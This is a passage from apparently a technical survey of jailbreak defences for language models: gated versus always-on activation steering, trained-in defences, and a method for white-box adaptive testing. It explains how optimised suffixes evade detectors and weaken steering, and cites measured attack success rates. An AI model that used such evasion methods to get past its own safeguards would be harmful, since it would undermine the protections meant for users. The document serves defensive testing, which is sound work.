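The formula shows where the extra refusals came from. The detector wrongly flagged 21% of the questions, and the steered model refused 94% of those, which accounts for about 20 points of the 46.3% refusal rate. The other 26 or 27 points are the model's own refusals on questions the detector passed. Without the gate, the refusal rate was 32.5%, so the flagged questions must have contributed only about 6 points, and the model would have answered roughly seven in ten of them.

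Bosco and Srinivasan report no always-on figure for OR-Bench-hard, so the gate's advantage on these questions is unknown. Even if always-on steering refused every question, the gate would lower the refusal rate by at most about 54 points, compared with 74 on XSTest with Falcon-Mamba. Harmless requests inside jailbreak templates can also cause false alarms if the detector's training didn't include them.

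### When the intervention backfires

On Mistral-7B, Bosco and Srinivasan's steering raised the success rate of role-play attacks, in which the model is asked to answer as a character, from 63.5% to 78.0%. The gate gave no protection, because the detector fired on every prompt and so switched the steering on each time. A detector trained to recognise harmful requests does not predict whether the intervention will work on them.

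A gate avoids a backfire only when it doesn't fire. This happened on RWKV-6, a recurrent model, where wrapping harmful requests in a role-play template reduced the detector's firing rate from 100% to zero. The gated model therefore behaved exactly like the undefended one, with an attack success rate of 19.0%. Bosco and Srinivasan then removed the gate and applied each intervention to every prompt:

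| Intervention on every prompt | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0% |
| Add the refusal direction | 8.0% |
| Remove the role-play direction | 77.5% |
| Do both | 57.0% |

When the intervention used the refusal direction, the detector's misses weakened the defence by 11 points. If the intervention had instead removed the role-play direction, the same misses would have prevented a 58.5-point increase. The second gated defence would have looked safer than its always-on version only because its detector failed.

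In one robot-control case, a gate beats an always-on defence for a better reason. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. An attacker can use an adversarial patch, a visual pattern optimised to make those movements go wrong. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (*Detect and Suppress*, 2026) looked for a trace of the patch inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into many features, only a few of them active at once. They found a feature that becomes more active when the patch is in view, and subtracted it when a linear probe detected the patch.

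The probe detected the patch 82% to 85% of the time and gave false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean observations. The figures below show how often the model $\pi_{0.5}$ completed its task.

| Condition | No defence | Gated | Always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 54.4% | 54.6% | 35.2% |
| Patch appears 3 times per run | 46.8% | 49.2% | 9.4% |
| Patch appears 10 times per run | 26.0% | 32.4% | 16.2% |

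Suppressing the feature all the time was worse than no defence, even under attack. The patch is visible for only part of a run, so an always-on defence also disturbs the model when the patch is out of view. The probe limits suppression to moments when it is likely to help. The role-play detector could not do this for steering.

The benefit of the gated defence is less certain. Each figure comes from 500 runs, so a gain of two or three points could be chance, though the gain from 26.0% to 32.4% is less likely to be. On a second model, SmolVLA, the gate lowered task success without an attack from 41.4% to 36.6%, while always-on suppression lowered it to 19.0%. Horiba and colleagues used an existing patch attack and leave unseen attacks to future work, so the results don't show how the defence performs against a patch designed to evade the probe.

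A builder who tests only plain requests can also miss a backfire. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé steered models of up to 8 billion parameters on every input to make them refuse fewer harmless requests while still refusing harmful ones. The steering mostly preserved refusal of plain harmful requests. Changes in the safety score, which runs from 0 to 1, ranged from a loss of 0.10 to a gain of 0.05. When the same requests were preceded by jailbreak prompts, every steering method lowered the score, by 0.05 to 0.30.

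Adding a second push towards compliance to repair an always-on defence may make the model less safe under jailbreaks. One method that Goyal and Daumé tested was designed to separate false refusals from true ones, but it still lowered Llama-8B's safety score under jailbreaks from 0.55 to 0.30. A tester therefore has to measure $H_{\text{on}}$ on attacked requests, because good behaviour on plain requests doesn't guarantee good behaviour under attack.

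Another option is to keep the steering on but apply it only to some tokens. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered the models back towards honesty or compassion. Two of their methods measure where each token's activation lies along the steering direction and move it only if it falls on the wrong side of a learned boundary. A third adds the same vector to every token.

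All three methods largely restored the intended behaviour. The selective methods did less damage to general capabilities and produced less repetition in long conversations, although one of them still reduced Llama's capabilities somewhat when steering it towards honesty. These experiments didn't involve refusal, but they suggest that a builder can reduce the side effects of steering without making a single decision for the whole prompt.

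### When the detector misses most attacks

A defence built on images shows how closely a gate's benefit follows how often its detector fires. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests an existing defence called ECSO against harmful requests disguised as code to complete or as problems in formal logic. In ECSO, the model judges whether its own answer is harmful. If so, it describes the attached image and answers again from the description alone.

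ECSO did almost nothing against disguised requests sent as text. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the code disguise succeeded 83% of the time with or without ECSO. Attaching an unrelated image, which Zhang and colleagues call a decoy, cut the success rate to 10%. A blank white image worked nearly as well, so the presence of an image seems to matter more than its content. Zhang and colleagues could not inspect the commercial models and offer this explanation only as a hypothesis.

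Attaching a decoy image to every request also makes the models refuse many harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked a small language model whether each request looked encoded, and attached the decoy only if it did. Each cell below gives the rates with no decoy, a gated decoy and a decoy on every request, in that order.

| Model | Code disguise succeeds | Logic disguise succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
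|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% / 18% / 18% | 42% / 36% / 23% | 9% / 10% / 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76% / 7% / 7% | 59% / 53% / 4% | 4% / 5% / 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 89% / 10% / 10% | 49% / 42% / 13% | 11% / 11% / 77% |

The detector caught nearly all the code disguises, and there the gate kept the full benefit. It caught only 12% to 16% of the logic disguises, and most of the benefit disappeared. If the requests it misses are no easier or harder to defend than the ones it catches, the general formula reduces to a weighted average:

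$$\text{ASR}_{\text{gated}} \approx f\,\text{ASR}_{\text{always}} + (1-f)\,\text{ASR}_{\text{off}},$$

where $f$ is again the firing rate and $\text{ASR}_{\text{off}}$ is attack success without the intervention. For GPT-4o mini and the logic disguise, this predicts 50% to 52%, close to the measured 53%. A builder can use the same calculation to estimate what a better detector would gain.

Nobody had optimised the logic disguise against this detector, so a detector can miss most attacks even when the attacker knows nothing about it. The success rates depend heavily on the judge model. When Zhang and colleagues had four judge models score the same answers to the code disguise, the rates differed by a factor of two to four. The differences between conditions are more reliable than the absolute rates.

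### Defences trained into the weights

A developer can also make a defence always-on by training it into the model. Two methods from 2024 that became standard examples both change the model's weights, so neither needs a detector or a steering vector at run time.

**Circuit breakers**, which Zou and colleagues introduced, disrupt the activations that lead to a harmful answer. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful and harmless text, comparing its activations $h_{\text{new}}$ with the original model's activations $h_{\text{old}}$. In simplified form, the training minimises

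$$c_1\max\big(0,\cos(h_{\text{new}},h_{\text{old}})\big)_{\text{harmful}} + c_2\,\|h_{\text{new}}-h_{\text{old}}\|_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The first term pushes activations on harmful text away from their original values, and the second keeps activations on harmless text where they were. The weights $c_1$ and $c_2$ balance the two terms. When a model trained this way begins a harmful answer, it may produce nonsense instead of a refusal, so a test needs to screen outputs for coherence.

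**Latent adversarial training** prepares the model for attacks on its activations. During training, an adversary looks for a small change $\delta$ to the activations that would make the model comply with a harmful request, and the developer trains the model to refuse anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta;\,h+\delta)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L$ is the loss for failing to refuse, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. The adversary changes the activations directly, so the developer doesn't have to find jailbreak text that would produce each change.

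How much a trained-in defence impairs harmless use depends on how well its training separates harmless requests from harmful ones. Both methods can include harmless examples to preserve normal behaviour, but those examples protect only requests that resemble them. A harmless question close to the boundary may share many activations with a harmful one, and then the training to preserve normal behaviour conflicts with the training against harmful requests. A gate's developer can respond to complaints by raising a threshold, whereas the developer of a trained-in defence has to train the model again. Herbster and colleagues raise the related objection that both methods require retraining before the threat appears.

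Schwinn and Geisler re-tested circuit breakers later in 2024 and broke them by changing the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. This gives an attacker more freedom than editing text, because most changes to the embeddings don't correspond to any word. The result counts against the claim that circuit breakers remove the ability to answer harmfully, but it doesn't measure how well they resist text-only attacks.

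### What tips the choice

The intervention's effect on harmless requests matters most to this choice when it is very large or very small. A fixed refusal message needs a detector, because sending it in response to every request would make the model useless. An intervention that barely affects harmless requests can run all the time, and adding a detector would only create opportunities to miss attacks. Steering falls between these extremes, and how much it affects harmless requests depends on the model and the steering strength.

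For cases in between, a builder can compare the two costs directly. Let $q$ be the share of requests that are attacks, and let $C$ be the number of harmless requests the builder would accept refusing to prevent one harmful answer. The always-on defence is the better choice when

$$q\,C\,(\text{ASR}_{\text{gated}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{always}}) > (1-q)(\text{OR}_{\text{always}}-\text{OR}_{\text{gated}}).$$

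Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack that uses the logic disguise. On GPT-4o mini, a decoy on every request lowers attack success by 49 points compared with the gated version and raises over-refusal by 9 points, so it is worth using if $C$ is above about 180. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it lowers attack success by 29 points and raises over-refusal by 66, so $C$ would have to exceed about 2,300. The attack share is invented, and a real calculation would need refusal rates from ordinary traffic. Under the code disguise, the gated and always-on versions stop the same number of attacks, so no value of $C$ justifies the extra refusals.

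The builder also has to use the detector's firing rate against real attackers, which depends on their access to the model. A black-box attacker has to find a prompt that evades the detector by trial and error, while a white-box attacker can optimise one. Bosco and Srinivasan found that an optimised attack on Mistral-7B weakened the gated defence mainly by evading its detector.

A builder who expects attackers of that kind should check how the model behaves undefended, because that is how it will behave when the detector fails. Under prefix injection, the undefended Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 28.0% of requests and Mistral-7B to 96.0%, so a missed attack is much more likely to draw a harmful answer from Mistral. A defence trained into the weights also has an advantage if attackers can run their own copy of the model, because they would have to edit or train it out, whereas they could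 just leave a gate off.

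## Designing a white-box test that shows which part failed

A builder choosing between a gated and an always-on defence needs to know how well the detector and the intervention each withstand an attacker who optimises against them. To find out, a tester runs several attacks against several versions of the same defence and compares the results prompt by prompt.

### Where the rules come from

The rules for such tests come from research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The standard attack uses the classifier's gradients to choose the alteration. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed that some defences stopped standard attacks only by making those gradients useless, and that adversarial examples still existed. It examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning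 conference, and circumvented seven.

Adaptive attacks then became the standard test, but researchers often ran them badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because testers have to tune them to each defence.

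Researchers now apply the same standard to language models. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) call adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks. If an attack on a gated defence is tuned only to the detector or only to the intervention, it leaves the other part untested.

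### Fix the attacker's access

The tester first writes down what the attacker can read and what they can change. A defence may survive an attacker with only prompt access because the right prompt was too hard to guess.

The rest of this procedure assumes the white-box access defined in the first section, where the attacker has gradients through the frozen defence but can change only the prompt. An attacker who could also change the weights could delete the defence, so the test would measure only the undefended model.

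"Frozen" means that the tester fixes the steering direction, its strength and the detector's threshold before the attack begins. Adjusting them after seeing the attacks would fit the defence to those attacks. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 200 benign prompts, then tested the detectors on 1,000 prompts, half benign and half adaptive attacks.

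Matching the detectors' false-positive rates makes them comparable, but only approximately. Ten false alarms in 200 is a rate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. A weakness can also come from one unlucky calibration, so Derya and Sunar repeated their attack with the defence calibrated on sets of different sizes.

### Four defences and four attacks

The tester then sets up the same model in four ways: with no defence, with the intervention always on, with the deployed gate, and with detect-then-refuse using the gate's detector and threshold. The tester runs attacks on each setup that target the plain model, the intervention, the detector, or the detector and intervention together. The table below shows what each combination of setup and attack measures.

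| Defence | Attack on the plain model | Attack on the intervention | Attack on the detector | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Whether the attack works at all | Whether prompts built to beat the intervention also work without it | Whether evasive prompts still get harmful answers | How strong the joint attack is with nothing in its way |
| Intervention always on | Whether the intervention stops an ordinary attack | Whether an attacker can overcome the intervention | Whether evading the detector also weakens the intervention | Whether the intervention would hold if the detector never missed |
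| Deployed gate | Protection from an attacker who ignores the defence | Protection from an attacker who ignores the detector | Harm that results from evading the detector | Protection in the worst case |
| Detect-then-refuse | Whether the detector catches an ordinary attack | Whether prompts built to beat the intervention also evade the detector by accident | Whether an attacker can evade the detector and still get a harmful answer | How much of the joint attack's success comes from misses |

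Two test conditions each isolate one part of the defence. In the first, the intervention is always on and the attack targets it. The detector plays no role, so every harmful answer is a failure of the intervention. In the second, the defence is detect-then-refuse and the attack targets the detector. Every flagged prompt gets a fixed message, so every harmful answer comes from a prompt the detector missed.

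Running the detector attack against the always-on intervention tests for the shared weakness described in the first section. If prompts optimised only to lower the detector's score also get more harmful answers from the always-on version than ordinary attacks do, the detector and the intervention probably rely on the same signal.

The tester should run every prompt from every attack through all four defences. The difference between the deployed gate and detect-then-refuse is then exactly the share of prompts that the detector flagged and the model still answered harmfully:

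$$\text{ASR}_{\text{gated}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{refuse}} = \mathbb{E}\big[g\,H_{\text{on}}\big].$$

Harmless requests need to go through the same four versions, so that the tester can measure over-refusal too.

Bosco and Srinivasan filled in much of this table for Mistral-7B, and the next section gives their results. Derya and Sunar ran a smaller version of the test on JBShield, which has separate detection and mitigation components. They scored the detector alone and then the full defence.

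A graded correction such as AlphaSteer needs a substitute for the always-on version, which the tester can create by holding the correction at its usual full size for every prompt. Comparing this substitute with the deployed version shows how much the attacker gained by shrinking the correction. Detect-then-refuse has no natural equivalent, because the tester would have to invent a threshold.

### What each attack optimises

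An optimised attack searches for a prompt that does well on an objective, which the tester can assemble from a few components.

| Attack aimed at | Components of the objective |
|---|---|
| Plain model | Compliance from the undefended model |
| Intervention | Compliance from the model with the intervention always on |
| Detector | A low detector score, and compliance from the undefended model |
| Both | A low detector score, and compliance from the model both with and without the intervention |

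The attack on the detector needs a compliance component because a prompt that asks for nothing harmful can easily get a low score. The tester can leave this component out if the search starts from a prompt that already jailbreaks the undefended model.

The joint attack has two compliance components, one for the undefended model and one for the steered model, because either may answer. A prompt that works on both succeeds whatever the detector decides, but an attack that rewards only evasion and compliance from the undefended model could miss it.

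A joint attack tries to make the model comply and to evade the detector, and these goals can conflict because a change that makes the model comply may also raise the detector's score. Zhang and colleagues combine the two goals in a weighted sum. If evasion gets nearly all the weight, the search may return prompts that pass the detector but produce nothing harmful, which would make the defence look stronger than it is. A failed joint attack is therefore weak evidence that the defence is robust if the tester tried only one weighting.

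To catch a badly built attack early, Bosco and Srinivasan confirm before the search that switching on the steering changes the attack's loss, the number that the search tries to lower. If the loss stays the same, the search is running against the plain model, and the supposed attack on the intervention is just the ordinary attack.

The other check is whether an attacker who knows the defence does at least as well against it as one who doesn't. The informed attacker could always reuse the ordinary attack's prompts, so a clearly lower success rate for the informed attacker points to a fault in its search.

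### What to log for each prompt

For each prompt and each version of the defence, the tester should record:

- the detector's score, including any separate scores that it combines
- whether the intervention ran, at which layers and how strongly
- the full reply and the judge's verdict on it
- whether the reply is coherent.

Recording whether the intervention ran prevents a common misreading of identical replies, because the replies alone can't show whether the detector or the intervention failed. In Bosco and Srinivasan's role-play test on RWKV-6, the gated and undefended models produced the same text because the detector never fired. On Zamba2-7B, the detector worked, but removing the role-play direction left all 60 replies unchanged.

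The strength of the intervention matters even with a hard gate. When Bosco and Srinivasan optimised suffixes against the steering on Mistral-7B, the suffixes lowered the detector's scores at individual layers, so the gate steered at fewer layers. A tester whose log recorded only "fired" would have mistaken this weaker steering for the full intervention and attributed any harmful answers to the steering itself.

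A detector that combines several scores can also fail on only one of them. JBShield flags a prompt only if a "toxic" score and a "jailbreak" score both exceed their thresholds. Derya and Sunar's attack lowered the toxic score but left the jailbreak score above its threshold, so a builder who logged both scores would know which one to repair.

### Attributing 20 successful attacks

Suppose a tester sends 100 attacked prompts to a deployed gate. The detector fires on 80, and 8 of those get harmful answers. It misses 20, and 12 of those get harmful answers. The formula from the first section gives

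$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.2 \times \tfrac{12}{20} + 0.8 \times \tfrac{8}{80} = 0.12 + 0.08 = 20\%.$$

On a first reading, the detector accounts for 12 successes and the intervention for 8. The other versions of the defence refine this, because they show what the same prompts would have done with the intervention on or off. Suppose they give these results for the 20 successful prompts:

| Detector | Harmful without the intervention | Harmful with it | Prompts | What failed |
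|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Yes | No | 9 | The detector |
| Missed | Yes | Yes | 3 | Both |
| Fired | Yes | Yes | 7 | The intervention, which was too weak |
| Fired | No | Yes | 1 | The intervention, which caused the harmful answer |

A better detector would not have helped with 3 of the 12 missed prompts, because the intervention would have failed on them too. Across all the test prompts, the always-on version has an attack success rate of 11%, assuming the intervention causes no other harmful answers, and detect-then-refuse has a rate of 12%. Replacing the steering with a fixed refusal would therefore help about as much as making the detector perfect, and doing both would stop all 20 successful attacks.

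The undefended model's answers also show how hard the test was. Suppose it answers 45 of the 100 prompts harmfully, 33 that the detector flagged and 12 that it missed. The intervention stopped 26 of the 33 harmful answers to flagged prompts, or 79%. The gated model gave safe answers to 72 of the 80 flagged prompts, but that 90% rate overstates the intervention's success because 47 of the 80 would have been safe with no defence.

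These figures hold only for this set of prompts. If the detector is repaired, an attacker will search again and may find prompts that beat the intervention more often. The builder can use the attribution to decide what to repair first, but measuring the gain requires a new attack on the repaired defence.

Separate averages can't replace the prompt-by-prompt log. Zhang and colleagues estimate how often an attack both jailbreaks the model and escapes detection by multiplying its success rate by the detector's miss rate. In the example, that gives 45% × 20% = 9%, but the actual rate in the log is 12%. The product is correct only if jailbreaking the model and evading the detector are independent, and an attack optimised for both is likely to make them correlated. With the same two averages, the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 20%.

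### An attack that can't break the undefended model

If the undefended model resists the attack, the test provides almost no information about the defence. Bosco and Srinivasan ran the same gradient-based suffix attack, with the same amount of computation, on three undefended models. It succeeded on 41.0% of requests to Mistral-7B, 6.7% to Qwen2.5-7B and 0.0% to Llama-3.1-8B, so even a defence that did nothing would have had a perfect score on that Llama model.

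They therefore report this test of their gate only on Mistral-7B. A tester who needs a result for Llama has to find a stronger attack first. Applying the Mistral result to Llama would be risky, because a model that resists this suffix attack may have other weaknesses and its detector may behave differently.

An attack can also be strong enough against the plain model but too weak against the defence. A search that has to satisfy several components at once is harder, so the same budget may leave it unfinished. Testers can check for this by seeing whether attack success is still rising when the search stops. If it is, the measured rate is only a lower bound on what the attacker could achieve.

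### A threshold that hides the gradient

A small change to the prompt usually doesn't change a hard gate's decision, so the decision's gradient is zero almost everywhere. At the threshold, where the decision jumps, the gradient doesn't exist. A gradient-based search that differentiates through the decision therefore has no information to guide it towards evading the detector. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) classes this as shattered gradients, one of the three kinds of obfuscated gradient.

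A failed search of this kind doesn't show whether evasive prompts exist. The tester should run the search on the detector's continuous score, then measure success against the real gate with its threshold restored.

Even the continuous score can cause trouble. If $s$ is the linear probe's weighted sum, the slope of its output $p = \sigma(s)$ is

$$\frac{dp}{ds} = p(1-p).$$

The slope of $p$ is largest, at 0.25, when the probe is undecided. On Falcon-Mamba, the median sum for harmful prompts was about 7.8, where the slope is only about 0.0004, some 600 times smaller. If the objective uses $p$, the compliance component can easily outweigh such a weak signal. Using the sum itself avoids this problem because its slope stays the same however confident the probe is.

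The textbook's other two kinds of obfuscated gradient also occur in defences for language models. Randomised defences, such as those that randomly alter the prompt before the model reads it, give a different gradient on each run. Defences that feed the output of one computation into the next can make gradients vanish or explode, which could affect the learned steering field described earlier because it takes several steps in a row.

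Ordinary software can block gradients too. Falcon-Mamba's fastest code doesn't support them, so Bosco and Srinivasan first used a gradient-free search and later ran the gradient attack through a slower version of the same computation. Running both kinds of search is a good general check, because if the gradient-free search does better, something is probably wrong with the gradients.

### Judges that misread the reply

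Judging a reply only by its opening can produce both false positives and false negatives. Bosco and Srinivasan removed the refusal direction from RWKV-6 and, as a control, removed a random direction instead. They scored the replies to harmful requests with a keyword check on the first 200 characters and with Llama Guard, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Two people also labelled a small sample.

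| Who judged | Harmful after removing the refusal direction | Harmful after removing a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword check on the opening | 28.3% | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard on the whole reply | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Two people, on 28 and 17 replies | 60.7% | 5.9% |

The keyword check missed many harmful replies because the model often apologised first and then complied. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in vision-language models, whose harmful answers often contained safety warnings. Llama Guard came closer to the human raters on the refusal direction but seems to have overcounted harm in the control. The human raters found one harmful reply out of 17 in the control, which is too small a sample to establish the true rate.

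A judge is more likely to make the opposite mistake, scoring a refusal as a successful attack, when the attack rewards an agreeable opening. The model may open agreeably and then refuse, and the judge may give the opening too much weight. If this happens mostly when the intervention is on, the judge's error will look like a failure of the intervention. Bosco and Srinivasan suspected this effect in their attack on the steering and relied on a second judge from a different model family.

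To check the judges, two people labelled 300 replies without knowing which model or defence had produced them. They agreed with each other 89.0% of the time on whether a reply gave harmful help. Where both raters agreed and a stored verdict was available, Llama Guard matched them on 92 of 97 replies, and all five of its errors counted a safe reply as harmful. ShieldGemma, the strictest judge, counted 10 replies as safe that the raters called harmful. Reporting both judges gives rough upper and lower estimates of the rate of harmful replies, but the stored verdicts covered only Falcon-Mamba, and the errors may differ on other models.

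Short replies can mislead even a judge that reads them in full. Most of Bosco and Srinivasan's results come from 64-token replies, which can end before a model that began by refusing returns to the harmful request.

### Broken text scored as a success

In Bosco and Srinivasan's comparison on Falcon-Mamba, attacks on a version of CAST appeared to succeed 100.0% of the time, yet only 9.5% of the replies to harmful requests were coherent. The intervention had failed, but the attacker mostly got repetitive text with no harmful information. A builder who relied on the 100% figure alone might increase the steering strength, when the fix would be to reduce it or estimate a better direction.

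The same error can make a defence look less restrictive than it is. When steering garbles the answer to a harmless question, a keyword check finds no apology and doesn't count the reply as a refusal. The tester should report broken replies as a separate outcome for both harmful and harmless requests.

Coherence screens also make mistakes. Bosco and Srinivasan used one that checks for repeated single tokens and another that checks for repeated pairs of words, and the two agreed on 88.1% of 750 replies. The pair-based screen caught repeated phrases that the token-based one missed, but it also rejected any reply shorter than four words. It would therefore record a very short refusal as broken text, so a person should read some of the rejected replies.

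### Evasion that changes the request

An attack can lower the detector's score by removing whatever made the request harmful. The detector is then right not to fire, so counting the prompt as a miss would be a mistake. To check for this, the tester can run the prompt on the undefended model and judge the reply against the *original* request. If the reply doesn't help with that request, the attacker has gained nothing by evading the detector.

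Restricting the attacker to an added suffix preserves the original wording but narrows the test. In their attack on the detector, Bosco and Srinivasan exclude an adversary who rewrites the harmful content, since this changes the request. However, an attacker can make the same request in different words, and persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harm signal in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. A defence that passes a suffix-only test may still miss reworded prompts, so the test report should state which edits the attacker could make.

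### How many prompts are enough

Small samples leave wide margins of error. For $k$ successes in $n$ attacks, with $\hat{p} = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

Five successes in 100 attacks give an interval of 2.2% to 11.2%, so the true rate could be less than half the measured 5% or more than double it. Even zero successes in 100 attacks are compatible with a true rate as high as 3.7%.

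Attribution makes the problem worse, because it divides the successes into smaller groups. In the worked example, 12 of the 20 successes came from prompts that the detector missed. The interval for that share is 39% to 78%, so the test doesn't establish that the detector is the weaker part. A tester who wants to know which part to repair first should base the sample size on the expected number of successful attacks.

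Testing every version of the defence on the same prompts recovers some precision, because the versions can be compared prompt by prompt. In the example, the deployed gate's interval is 13.3% to 28.9% and the always-on version's is 6.3% to 18.6%. These intervals overlap, but the gate did worse on all nine prompts where the two versions gave different outcomes. If neither version were better, a split that one-sided would occur about once in 256 tests.

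## Optimising an attack through the steering step: the direct experiment

Bosco and Srinivasan ran the most direct test so far of whether an attacker can overcome steering by optimising against it. They gave a gradient-based attacker the steering direction, its strength and the layers it acts on, and left steering on while the attacker searched for suffixes. On Mistral-7B, the resulting suffixes rarely worked when steering ran on every prompt, but against the deployed gate they worked almost as often as ordinary suffixes do on an undefended model.

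### Two searches on one model

Bosco and Srinivasan fitted a separate suffix to each of 100 harmful requests, using two searches. Let $q$ be the request, $s$ the suffix, $M$ the undefended model and $M_{\text{on}}$ the same model steered on every prompt. The loss $L$ is low when the model is likely to open its reply agreeably. The searches look for

$$s_{\text{plain}} = \arg\min_s L\big(M(q+s)\big), \qquad s_{\text{steered}} = \arg\min_s L\big(M_{\text{on}}(q+s)\big).$$

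Steering only adds a constant to a layer's output, so gradients pass through it unchanged, whereas the gate's threshold would have blocked them. Searching with the steering always on avoids this problem but leaves the detector out of the loss, so neither search optimised for a lower detector score.

Both searches had the same budget, and steering was applied at its deployed strength. The table gives attack success on Mistral-7B. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard are the judge models, and the pooled figures cover 300 requests over three random seeds. A dash marks a figure that Bosco and Srinivasan don't report.

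| Suffixes fitted to | Tested on | ShieldGemma, one seed | ShieldGemma, pooled | Llama Guard, one seed | Llama Guard, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | No defence | 16.0% | 17.7% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Plain model | Deployed gate | 5.0% | 3.7% | 18.0% | 18.7% |
| Steered model | No defence | 16.0% | – | 42.0% | – |
| Steered model | Deployed gate | 12.0% | 15.3% | 44.0% | – |
| Steered model | Always-on steering | 5.0% | 2.3% | – | – |

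The gate worked well against plain suffixes. The detector fired on all 100 attacked prompts in the single-seed run, and over three seeds the gate cut the attack success rate from 17.7% to 3.7%, as judged by ShieldGemma. With suffixes fitted to the steered model, the success rate against the gate rose to 15.3%. The 95% intervals for the two gated rates (2.1% to 6.4% and 11.7% to 19.8%) don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

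Measured against the undefended attack success rate of 17.7%, the gate prevented 14.0 points of attack success with the plain suffixes but only 2.4 with the steered-model suffixes, a loss of about five sixths of its protection. The comparison is imperfect because the 17.7% was measured with the plain suffixes. Bosco and Srinivasan give an undefended rate for the steered-model suffixes only in the single-seed run, where it was 16.0% for both types. In that run, the gate prevented 11 points with the plain suffixes and 4 with the steered-model ones.

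That run also makes the gate look better. If the pooled figures include it, the other two seeds together produced 34 successes in 200 against the gate (17.0%) and 2 in 200 against always-on steering (1.0%).

### Tracing the successes to the detector

Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that an attacker can exploit the detector but not the steering. For these suffixes, the totals support them even without a log for each prompt. With steering on every time, the model gave 7 harmful answers in 300. Behind the gate it gave 46. If the gate makes one decision per prompt, the prompts on which it fired can account for at most 7 of those 46, so the detector must have missed at least 39. In the notation of the first section,

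$$f\,d \le 2.3\%, \qquad\text{so}\qquad (1-f)\,m \ge 15.3\% - 2.3\% = 13.0\%.$$

The paper explains this slightly differently, saying that the suffix lowered the detector's scores at individual layers, so the gate steered at fewer of them. This doesn't fit the paper's description of the gate, which scores each prompt once. The settings for Mistral-7B list one detector, at layer 18, and eight steered layers between 10 and 24. A single score can only switch all eight on or off together. Either the gate in this experiment had a detector at every steered layer, or the explanation is loosely worded.

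A builder would want to know whether the gate is all-or-nothing or decides layer by layer. In the first case, every missed prompt reached a completely undefended model. In the second, some steering was still running when the model gave harmful answers, and the attacker needed only to weaken it. Steering on Mistral loses its effect quickly as it weakens. At three quarters of the deployed strength, prefix injection succeeded 39.0% of the time, up from 15.0% at full strength. Removing layers isn't the same as lowering the strength, but if the effect is similar, switching off two or three of the eight layers could be enough. The firing rate for these suffixes would help to settle the question, but Bosco and Srinivasan don't report it.

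They also describe the attack inconsistently. In discussing limitations, they attribute the rise from 3.7% to 15.3% to optimising against the deployed system, including its detector, but the appendix that reports the experiment describes a search through always-on steering. The appendix is probably right, because it explains how the gradient reaches the suffix and how they checked that the steering was active.

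On that account, 15.3% is a poor guide to how well the detector resists attack, because the suffixes evaded it even though nobody designed them to. An attacker who added the detector's score to the loss could probably evade it more often, and the deployed gate has only about two points of protection left.

### Why the detector's score might fall

An attack optimised without the detector can still lower the detector's score if it has to change the detector's input. In Mistral-7B, that input is the attention output averaged over the prompt's tokens, and the gate also steers at the attention output. A suffix that makes the steered model comply may have to change the attention output strongly, which would also change what the detector receives.

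Arditi and colleagues found a mechanism that could produce this effect. In their small Qwen model, they picked out the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful instructions. Appending an adversarial suffix sharply reduced those contributions and shifted the heads' attention from the harmful instruction to the suffix. A random suffix of the same length did not cause this shift.

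If the Mistral suffixes worked in this way, the attention outputs would carry less information about the harmful request, for the detector as well as for refusal. A search through the steered model might favour suffixes that divert attention more strongly, because they also have to overcome the steering. That would explain why the detector fired on every prompt with the plain suffixes but not with the suffixes found through the steered model. Nobody has tested this on Mistral, but it could be tested by comparing where the heads attend under the two kinds of suffix.

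It would also be an unusual case of the shared weakness described in the first section, because the attacker aimed at the intervention, failed to defeat it, and disabled the detector instead.

### The same attack on Falcon-Mamba

On Falcon-Mamba-7B, the state-space model, the detector fired on all 100 prompts that carried a suffix optimised against the steered model. The gated defence therefore steered every time, so its result also holds for always-on steering.

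| Suffixes fitted to | Judge | No defence | Deployed gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | Llama Guard | 22.0% | 6.0% |
| Plain model | ShieldGemma | 15.0% | 3.0% |
| Steered model | Llama Guard | 15.0% | 1.0% |

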